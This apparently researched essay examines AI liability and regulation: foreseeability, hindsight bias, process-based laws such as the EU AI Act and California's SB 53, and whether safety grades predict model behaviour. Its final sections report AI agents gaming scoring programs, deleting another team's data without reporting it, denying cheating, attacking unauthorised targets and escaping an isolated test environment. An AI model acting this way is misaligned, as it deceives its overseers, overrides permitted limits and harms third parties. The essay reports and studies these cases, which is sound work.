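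Dealing with a risk doesn't always mean eliminating it. According to the Law Gazette, two of the judges in *Jolley* said that "reasonably foreseeable" does not refer to a fixed probability, and that a court must also consider the burden of avoiding the risk. The council could have eliminated the risk by taking the boat away. The meal-planning company can't prevent every bad reply without withdrawing the product, but it could send conversations about fainting to a trained person.

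Under an output standard, the company can be made to pay for the student's treatment even if no one could have expected the reply. In practice, laws based on the product often use foreseeability to limit liability. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that product liability generally limits a manufacturer's responsibility for harm from misuse that was not reasonably foreseeable. The company might then have to pay the student, however careful it had been, but not the smugglers' victims.

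Some scholars worry that negligence law will fail when a model does something that nobody could have predicted. Ramakrishnan attributes this view to Gabriel Weil, who argues that a court can't fault a developer who took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision to release the model careless. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer who knows that its model may do dangerous things, without knowing which, is in a similar position if the danger is large enough.

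Developers seem reluctant to argue that harm from their systems was unpredictable. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer answered a complaint about dangerous model behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. Yao reports that a California law, AB 316, restricts a related argument by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

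### After the first reports

An unforeseeable harm can become foreseeable as people learn more. The shipping company in *The Wagon Mound* was not held liable for the fire because of what people could reasonably have known about furnace oil at the time. A company that spilled the same oil after reading about that fire would have had a much weaker defence. The Litigation Letter's *Children's Mischief is Foreseeable* reports that residents in *Jolley* had complained about the boat, yet it stayed there for over two years.

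If the student's family complains to the meal-planning company, the company can't claim that the next such reply was unforeseeable. If the story reaches the newspapers, its competitors can't easily claim that either, because a reasonable developer keeps up with failures in similar products. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable after a series of recent cyber incidents. Jurors shouldn't apply those incidents too broadly. A report that one company's agent broke into a computer network is a warning about agents with similar access, but a meal-planning company can learn almost nothing about its own product from it.

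A specific warning can even create a duty. Rane discusses *Tarasoff*, a 1976 Californian case in which a patient had threatened to kill a particular woman and later did so. The court held that such a threat could oblige the therapists to protect her. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that many commercial AI systems score conversations for risk, so companies sometimes receive specific warnings automatically. The paper argues that a system's predictions can help to show that a harm was foreseeable, much as courts already use manufacturers' internal risk assessments. If the meal planner's filter had marked the student's message as high-risk and the assistant had replied as usual, the company would find it hard to claim that it did not know about the risk.

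### The incentive not to look

This creates a problem for companies that test their products. Ramakrishnan explains that test records can help a victim prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the company. In other dangerous industries, regulators often push companies to test and disclose anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation to avoid testing is probably greater in AI because AI regulation is much weaker.

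Deliberate ignorance is usually no legal defense. *Operational Agency* quotes a 1998 ruling that treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would reveal. That standard works well enough for the meal planner, since almost any specialist would have suggested testing it on eating disorders. It is harder to apply to obscure failures, because the victim must show that a reasonable company would have run a particular test and that the test would have exposed the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it can be hard to trace harm to specific design choices, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk.

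Ramakrishnan considers strict liability at most a partial solution to this problem. The company would have to pay regardless of what it knew, but evidence of guilty knowledge would still increase the damages, and victims would still have to prove that the product harmed them. Suppose a developer can either let anyone download its model or offer access only through its own servers, which can keep records of use. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims will find it harder to prove which model was involved. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury will find the riskier option of allowing downloads careless, whereas strict liability removes that reason for restraint.

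Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts should have the power to check that developers investigate risks properly. Rane also favours rules that compel companies to share what they find, with safe harbours in some cases. Compulsory testing looks like the better remedy, because it means a company gains much less by choosing not to look for risks. Courts can still hold companies responsible for what they should have known, but that rule is weakest for new kinds of failure, where society most needs the tests.

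### Judging foresight with hindsight

Courts must decide, after a harm has happened, whether it was foreseeable. The Privy Council insisted that the test was reasonable foresight and not "the hindsight of a fool". However, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) showed with a mock negligence case that people find it hard to separate foresight from hindsight.

They used a well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant was careless if

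B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. In the experiment, a city could pay a bridge operator $100,000 a year to watch a drawbridge through the winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost about $1,000,000, so the operator was worth the money if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

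The participants, 76 Stanford undergraduates, each heard a recording of about half an hour with slides. Twenty-five of them heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly identical testimony at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

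| Group | Thought the precaution was necessary |
|---|---|
| Before any flood | 6 of 25 (24 percent) |
| After the flood, ordinary instructions | 15 of 26 (58 percent) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56 percent) |

So most participants in the trial groups found the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of the planning group would have made. The warning, which also asked participants to think of other ways events could have turned out, made no detectable difference.

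The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The participants decided alone rather than as a jury, and nobody told the trial groups that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Hindsight bias may not be the only error involved. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* notes that outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey measured, also affects judgements of negligence.

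Kamin and Rachlinski also mention that the planning group may have been wrong, because people may underestimate disasters that haven't happened yet. This is a problem for process standards, because a regulator who reviews a meal planner before its launch is in the planning group's position and may approve a product that needed another safeguard. A jury that sees the student's medical records may instead demand a safeguard that wasn't worth its cost.

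Baron and Hershey accepted that an outcome can also be useful evidence, and *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have not systematically considered when an outcome shows how likely the harm was beforehand. Suppose a court initially thinks the yearly flood risk was equally likely to be 5 percent or 20 percent. A flood in the first year is four times as likely if the higher figure is right, so the court should now be 80 percent confident in the higher figure. The flood is evidence about the river, but it counts against the city only if the city had better information than the court, such as unpublished measurements. AI developers often have better information, in their test results and records of conversations.

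### When nobody knows the odds

Hand's formula also requires a value for P, which developers often don't have. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that current AI regulation relies on risk management, which presumes knowledge of outcomes that nobody has. Generative models produce endlessly varied results, and people use them in social settings that are also hard to predict. Such regulation therefore can't prevent harms that nobody can know about in advance. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses, compensation for victims, and insurance.

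The argument draws on a distinction that AEI's *Who will monitor the AI monitors and what should they watch* traces to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. But the legal test requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, and a company can foresee a harm without knowing its probability. The meal-planning company may not know how often its assistant will encourage a sick user to eat less, but it can easily imagine that happening.

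The company may not need a precise probability to choose a safeguard. If sending worrying conversations to a trained person costs $20,000 a year and one hospital case costs $200,000, the company only has to judge whether the safeguard has more than a 10 percent chance of preventing such a case each year. With hundreds of thousands of users, it probably does.

Howell's argument is much stronger for harms that nobody has imagined. No risk assessment can list them, so a process standard can require little more than that companies watch for trouble and respond quickly. The first victims will often recover nothing under negligence law. Insurance could pay them, but insurers need some idea of the odds to set a price. They can cap payouts at first and adjust prices as claims arrive, which should work for frequent, modest losses but would leave most of the cost of a rare disaster uncovered.

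## Why do many AI laws regulate the developer's process?

Legislators who write rules for generative AI have to decide what to require before anyone knows how people will use it. The European Union, California and New York have mostly told developers to assess their own risks, write a plan to address them, and follow it. Supporters of this approach argue that regulators couldn't write or enforce the alternatives, and that nobody yet knows enough to try.

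### Ruling out the alternatives

Coglianese and Crum arrive at management-based regulation largely by ruling out the alternatives. They start with how much AI systems differ in their designs, their uses and the problems they cause. A tool that misreads cancer scans and a faulty automatic brake in a car need different remedies. Even a single general-purpose model can cause problems that have little in common. The same language model might invent court cases for a lawyer and, inside a social media app, contribute to a teenager harming herself.

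This variety is first a reason not to prescribe a design, because even developers often can't predict what a given design will do. Engineers created the transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, for language tasks, and were surprised by how well it also handled images. In a companion article, *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum consider a ban on using race as an input, which is meant to prevent discrimination. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban could stop a developer from checking whether it does.

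Under a performance standard, the regulator has to say which results matter and measure them. Coglianese and Crum think this could work where a general model does one narrow job, such as checking citations in a legal research tool. For a model with thousands of uses, the list of results would never be complete. They have similar doubts about making firms publish test scores. Firms can learn to do well on a test without reducing the real problem, and few consumers can understand the technical documents in which developers report the scores.

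Liability avoids some of these difficulties, because nobody has to know in advance whether bad data, a poor design or careless tuning will cause the harm. But it applies only after somebody has been harmed. The victim may also have to work out whether the data supplier, the developer, the company that adapted the model or the user was at fault. Firms that can't predict court rulings may not change their behaviour much, and very strict liability could discourage useful products as well as harmful ones.

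The remaining option is to require firms to manage their own risks. A developer would have to study the likely uses of its model, plan for the dangers, try to make the model misbehave before release, collect complaints afterwards, fix the problems it finds and repeat the process. Government officials or outside auditors would review the plan and check whether the firm follows it. In the meal-planning example, the regulator could read the company's plan and ask why it left out eating disorders, even if the regulator had not thought of them when it wrote the rule.

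Coglianese and Crum suggest that such a review might have prevented a death in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car hit a woman crossing a dark street. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine what she was, and the person supposed to be monitoring the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. They say an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. That's plausible, but such a precaution also looks more obvious after the accident, as the drawbridge experiment showed.

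The last step in the argument is the weakest. If AI is too varied for a regulator to set a good test, the regulator may also struggle to tell when a firm has set itself an easy one. Coglianese and Crum partly accept this, saying that regulators will need money and technical staff and will have to keep watching firms, which may otherwise make less effort. They also think process rules can be combined with more specific ones. A law could, for example, require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. So the argument is a good reason to base AI regulation on process rules, but not to leave out specific rules where the danger is well understood.

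### Acting on weak evidence

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, and said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this objection is stronger against some kinds of rule than others. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. If scientists are unsure whether an ingredient is harmful, that may be a fair reason to delay the ban, but it is hardly a reason to delay the label, which would help people find out whether the ingredient is harmful.

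The argument depends on the claim that the evidence won't emerge on its own. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. They also warn against relying on a clean record, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If only developers hold the information and have little reason to share it, legislatures may wait a long time for evidence.

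Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, internal and independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, before the state laws described below, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had adopted one.

Casper and colleagues think a mistaken process rule would do little harm, because some companies would just do more paperwork than necessary. This is convincing for registration, but less so for an independent assessment of every advanced model, which takes scarce experts and could delay a release. They point out, however, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to assessing risks. Some critics fear that the paperwork will lead to harsher laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only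 if the information persuaded legislators that they were necessary.

The two arguments support the same laws for now but could later support different ones. Coglianese and Crum argue for process rules because AI is varied, which will probably remain true. Casper and colleagues rely more on how little is known today. If a few years of reports showed that a certain capability regularly led to serious harm, their argument would give legislators no reason not to ban it. Coglianese and Crum would still ask whether a regulator could define and detect the capability.

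### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the courts.

Article 9 requires the provider (the Act's word for the developer) of such a system to run a risk management system for as long as the system is in use. The provider has to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and keep this work up to date. Coglianese and Crum consider this a clear case of management-based regulation, unlike Article 5's fixed bans on practices such as social scoring by governments. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably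 reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues think it may therefore miss harms that emerge when a system interacts with the world in ways its provider did not anticipate.

Article 15 looks more like an output standard. High-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. But the article sets no figure comparable to the 85 percent in the American rule on child-resistant packaging. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Since the Act doesn't define an appropriate level, an official who wants to challenge the provider's choice will probably end up examining the process the provider used to make it.

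Gardhouse and colleagues add that some tasks, like the question about the retirement age, have no agreed right answer to measure accuracy against. Their example is an AI agent (a system that acts by itself to reach a goal) that has to divide limited housing aid. Robustness, meaning stable behaviour when conditions change, suits agents better than accuracy does, but the Act mostly treats robustness as resistance to technical faults, with backup systems as the main remedy.

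None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay, and the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a general-purpose chatbot will count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone won't be enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

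Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must all document how they trained and tested the model and inform the companies that build on it. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, which could cause harm across the EU. These developers must test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, reduce the large-scale risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

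A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The code names four risks that developers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. The developer works through scenarios, estimates the harm and tests the model, including with the tools it would have as an agent. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it isn't, the developer must restrict or hold back the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A process duty can therefore stop a release, although the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

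A provider that fails in these duties breaches the Act, whether or not anybody has been hurt. Under Article 99, the fine for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same maximum for developers of general-purpose models who acted intentionally or negligently. Harm still affects the amount, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider how many people suffered and how badly. Like Nagel's two drivers, two equally careless providers could be treated differently, with one paying a larger fine because its system happened to do more harm.

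Under Article 82, an authority that finds that a compliant high-risk system still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must make the provider remove the danger. This amounts to a small output standard inside a process law. The provider has not committed a breach, so it pays no fine. Other laws on liability determine whether it owes the victims compensation.

### California and New York

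A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those that also have yearly revenue above $500 million.

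A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models and how it responds to incidents. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. These rules cover only catastrophic risk, so they would not apply to the cases of the diner with the allergy and the student with the eating disorder. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

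A large developer breaks this law only if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its own framework. None of these violations depends on how dangerous the model is. A company that falls slightly short of an ambitious framework breaks the law, even if it does more than a company that complies with a modest one. This gives companies a reason to write cautious and rather vague frameworks, though a vague one may look bad beside a competitor's. The legislature says in its opening findings that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no later section makes this a duty.

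An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, a company only has to describe its approach to using third parties.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its broad duties lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that, after the amendments, a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million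 instead of $30 million. The amended text from the New York State Senate lists the same four kinds of breach as California's law, but some details differ.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| The framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
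| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Suppose a developer fully follows its framework, and its agent still carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. Under either law, the developer must report the attack but pays no penalty for the damage. The victims can still sue it under ordinary law, because both statutes leave existing duties and remedies unchanged. New York's statute doesn't let private people sue over a breach of the Act itself, and it expressly allows the developer to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

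In such a lawsuit, the developer could offer the framework and risk assessments, like test records, as evidence of reasonable care, or the victims could use them to show that the developer foresaw the harm.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some process rules concern the company more than any particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the company. Most earlier proposals applied to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that such a threshold can become outdated as training methods change, and that much of the danger depends on how the company behaves in general, including how well it guards its secrets. They suggested that the laws apply based on a feature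 of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development.

The California and New York state laws both use revenue to decide which developers are large, although New York's first version used computing power. Both still apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. They also cover what a company does with its models internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, by default every three months. An output standard would help little here, because no customer has seen any output.

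Gardhouse and colleagues also think that rules built around individual models or systems will often miss the risks of agents, because those risks depend on the tools and permissions people give the agents. That supports looking beyond the model, but it supports looking at the businesses that use agents as much as at the companies that develop them.

Revenue is a crude measure of danger. A laboratory with rich investors but few customers could train a very capable model and avoid most of the duties, whereas a threshold based on research spending would probably cover it. Under both laws, a smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about its models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. But the penalty clauses refer only to large developers, so it's unclear how enforceable these duties are. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might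 pose catastrophic risks in future and said it might then need another law.

### Monitoring without a guarantee

Critics of process rules object that a company can obey all of them and still do serious harm. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude that under Article 26 of the AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system guarantees that it has monitoring in place, "but not that harm will be avoided". The only firm duty they find is to suspend a system when there is reason to think it may be dangerous. The quoted remark applies about as well to most of the developers' duties described above.

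They also complain that compliance becomes a box-ticking exercise. An official can confirm that a test took place without judging whether the test was good, and the required steps improve safety only if legislators guessed correctly which ones would matter. Unexpected harms can also fall outside the Act's categories. Reed and colleagues give the example of deepfakes, which don't fit neatly into the high-risk class, and the EU has since turned to banning systems that create fake nude images of people. The complaint about guessing is fairer to rules that list each document a company must produce than to Article 9, which lets the provider choose its measures.

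Even a careful process can miss many problems. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first trial lost money, so Anthropic improved the model and its oversight, and the second trial went much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, a new group of people still found ways to exploit the same system, which lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

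Reed and colleagues compare the AI Act with laws that require a result, such as European data protection law. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever uses such a system is responsible for what it does. Under a law that regulated only the process, the tax authority might have had a better defence if it had kept thorough records of its risk assessments.

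Defenders of management rules can reply that laws about results are often weaker in practice than they appear. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators in these fields publish guidance and then go easier on firms that follow it. In practice, the duty becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but much weaker than a guarantee. Coglianese and Crum concede that good results from management rules are "never guaranteed". On their argument, management rules should be compared with rules that a regulator could actually write and enforce for general-purpose AI, and whether they reduce harm is then a question for evidence.

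Casper and colleagues go further, replying that documents change behaviour once outsiders can use them. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, for the same reason that companies may avoid testing. A law that makes every developer record its risks and precautions removes this option. The public and the courts can then compare developers, and one that takes fewer precautions than its competitors will have to explain why. Casper and colleagues would give courts an explicit power to make that comparison. When they surveyed six countries and the EU in February 2025, none had given courts this power.

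The strength of this reply depends on how much of the documents outsiders can see. California and New York both let developers black out trade secrets and security details, and exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Outsiders will therefore see much more of what developers promise than of what goes wrong. California's protection for whistleblowers and the penalty for misleading statements help, but both depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem and being willing to speak up. Under the yearly audits that California dropped, an independent person would have checked regularly. Without them, a company's overly easy tests may go undetected until its model does harm.

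## Does a responsible process make the outputs safer?

Process rules are based on the assumption that companies that manage their risks well make safer products. Researchers have tested this assumption in factories, where they can measure the pollution. For AI, the evidence is mainly grades for companies' safety practices and separate tests of how their models behave, and the grades only roughly match the test results.

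### Factories that had to plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. A factory had to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing the risk.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to test whether these regulations reduced pollution. The study compared changes in each plant's releases, which is fairer than comparing totals because some states have dirtier industries than others. Plants under the regulations reduced their toxic releases by more pounds than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source by producing less waste.

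This is encouraging for process standards, because the rules required only planning and pollution still fell. But the states chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases, and may have underreported them if they expected nobody to check. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports.

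Factory managers can also tell whether their plan is working, because they can measure how much of a chemical they buy and how much leaves the site. The company behind the meal-planning assistant has no similar figure for harmful advice. Bennear's result therefore supports planning rules most strongly where somebody also measures the output.

### Approving the developer instead of the device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried something closer to a pure process standard for software. It reviews many medical devices individually before they go on sale, which is awkward for software that developers update constantly. In July 2017 it launched a pilot to see whether it could rely more on assessing the developer.

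FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the plan's four parts. The FDA would appraise the organisation, decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and then monitor the product in real use. According to the agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), one premise was that consistent and rigorous processes result in safe and effective software.

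FDA staff first took old applications and replaced some of the usual documents with a summary of an appraisal. A detailed report could work, and so could a bare statement that the developer was precertified, provided nobody expected the reviewer to look further. Medium-length summaries were the least useful and raised more questions than they answered. The agency then planned to put new products through the normal review and compare the result with a mock application based on the appraisal.

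The law limited this second test in several ways. The FDA restricted the pilot to nine companies because it would have needed approval from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more. It could formally use the new approach in only one type of review, so few products were eligible. Any special requirements it set for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from companies it had never appraised. It also couldn't compel participants to hand over more than existing law required.

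The FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 and said it needed new powers from Congress. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes one expert who was not surprised and felt vindicated, having warned the agency about this early on.

The pilot therefore never established whether well-run developers make safer devices, but it did produce some useful findings about how to assess a developer. The FDA collected 250 measures of performance, in categories such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawals of faulty updates). It learned more from figures that showed whether a process was working than from reading written procedures alone. It also found that some organisations could show only that they had followed their procedures, while more mature ones could point to specific occasions when they had used their figures to improve a product. An inspector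 at the meal-planning company could apply the same test by asking for an example of a complaint that led to a better filter.

The finding most relevant to AI is that an appraisal of the organisation could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The FDA thought these reviews were particularly valuable for risky and novel products, though it hoped appraisals could shorten them. A new general-purpose model is novel almost by definition, so on this reasoning each one should be tested, even if its developer has an excellent record.

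### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the broadest attempt to grade how responsibly AI companies work. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public documents, news reports and survey answers, and seven outside experts then graded nine companies. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas. Each area's grade is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

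Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Most of the index concerns process, such as whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities, publishes a safety framework and protects whistleblowers. But one area, Current Harms, is meant to cover results. Four of its nine indicators are scores on tests of models' behaviour, and the others include privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military work. The overall grade therefore reflects behaviour as well as process, so using it to predict behaviour is partly circular.

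Comparing areas within the index makes more sense. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both failed on Risk Assessment, which covers testing by the company and by outsiders, yet both received a C- for Current Harms. Meta did better than either on Risk Assessment, with a D+, but worse on Current Harms, with a D-. The three companies with the best Risk Assessment grades also had the best Current Harms grades. The two grades are therefore somewhat correlated, but a company's grade for its testing is a poor guide to how its products will score.

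A company can also get a bad grade because it says little about itself. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has the most extensive AI law, but it also didn't answer the survey.

### What happens when models can cheat

*Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, tests the models themselves. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or complete a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

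*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

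| Company | Overall grade in the index | Grade for Risk Assessment | How often its agents cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% <br> Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% <br> GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% <br> Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6% <br> Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | D- | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

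Ranking the companies by their best results gives the same order as the index, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. Google is third and xAI is last. But a random ordering of four companies would match the index at least this closely one time in six.

The Google results are a bigger problem for company-level ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and more often than the model from xAI, which failed the index. A customer who chose Gemini 3.8 Flash because of Google's respectable safety grade would have chosen poorly, at least for this kind of work. Random variation between runs can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Gemini models, though it could explain the one between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

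The Google models may differ because Google improved its training between the two generations, in which case the results show a process getting better. Flash is also Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, and a developer may put less safety work into those, or the same work may succeed less often on them. A single grade for the company can't distinguish between these explanations. The index also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, months before Google released the Gemini 4 models.

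The ranking can also change with the type of test. Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked.

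OpenAI's record is also more mixed than its score of 0.8 percent suggests. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity evaluations with its cyber safeguards turned off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version, so OpenAI may have fixed some of this. Still, the company that led the index on Risk Assessment had produced a model that behaved worse than its predecessors in an important respect.

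Testing sometimes causes harm itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring program. A developer would normally get credit under a process standard for running such a benchmark, but the standard should also cover how securely the developer runs it.

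### Why a few companies can't settle the question

Even a perfect match between grades and behaviour wouldn't prove that good processes cause good behaviour. A rich company can afford both a large safety team and better engineers, and the engineers might be the reason its agents cheat less. A company might also improve its process because an earlier model embarrassed it, in which case the companies with the worst histories would have the best processes.

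Bennear could deal with some of these problems because there were thousands of plants, only some of them under the new rules. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Comparing 20 models instead of four companies helps less than it seems to, because models from the same company share staff, data and methods. California's law also applied to all the large developers it covers from the same day, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with.

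A better study would follow the same companies over time. If one developer began letting outsiders test its models before release and another didn't, researchers could compare how their next few models changed. They would need to run the same tests on each model, and probably study several practices this way before a pattern emerged. Until someone does this, the evidence fits the view that careful companies tend to make safer models, but it gives no good estimate of how much their care contributes.

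### How a process becomes paperwork

A responsible process is only loosely connected to safer outputs, partly because companies often choose what the process covers and so can run every test they planned and still miss a danger. The index's reviewers criticised xAI because its evaluations had no data on whether its models could help automate AI research, and because no procedure connected a dangerous test result to the decision to release.

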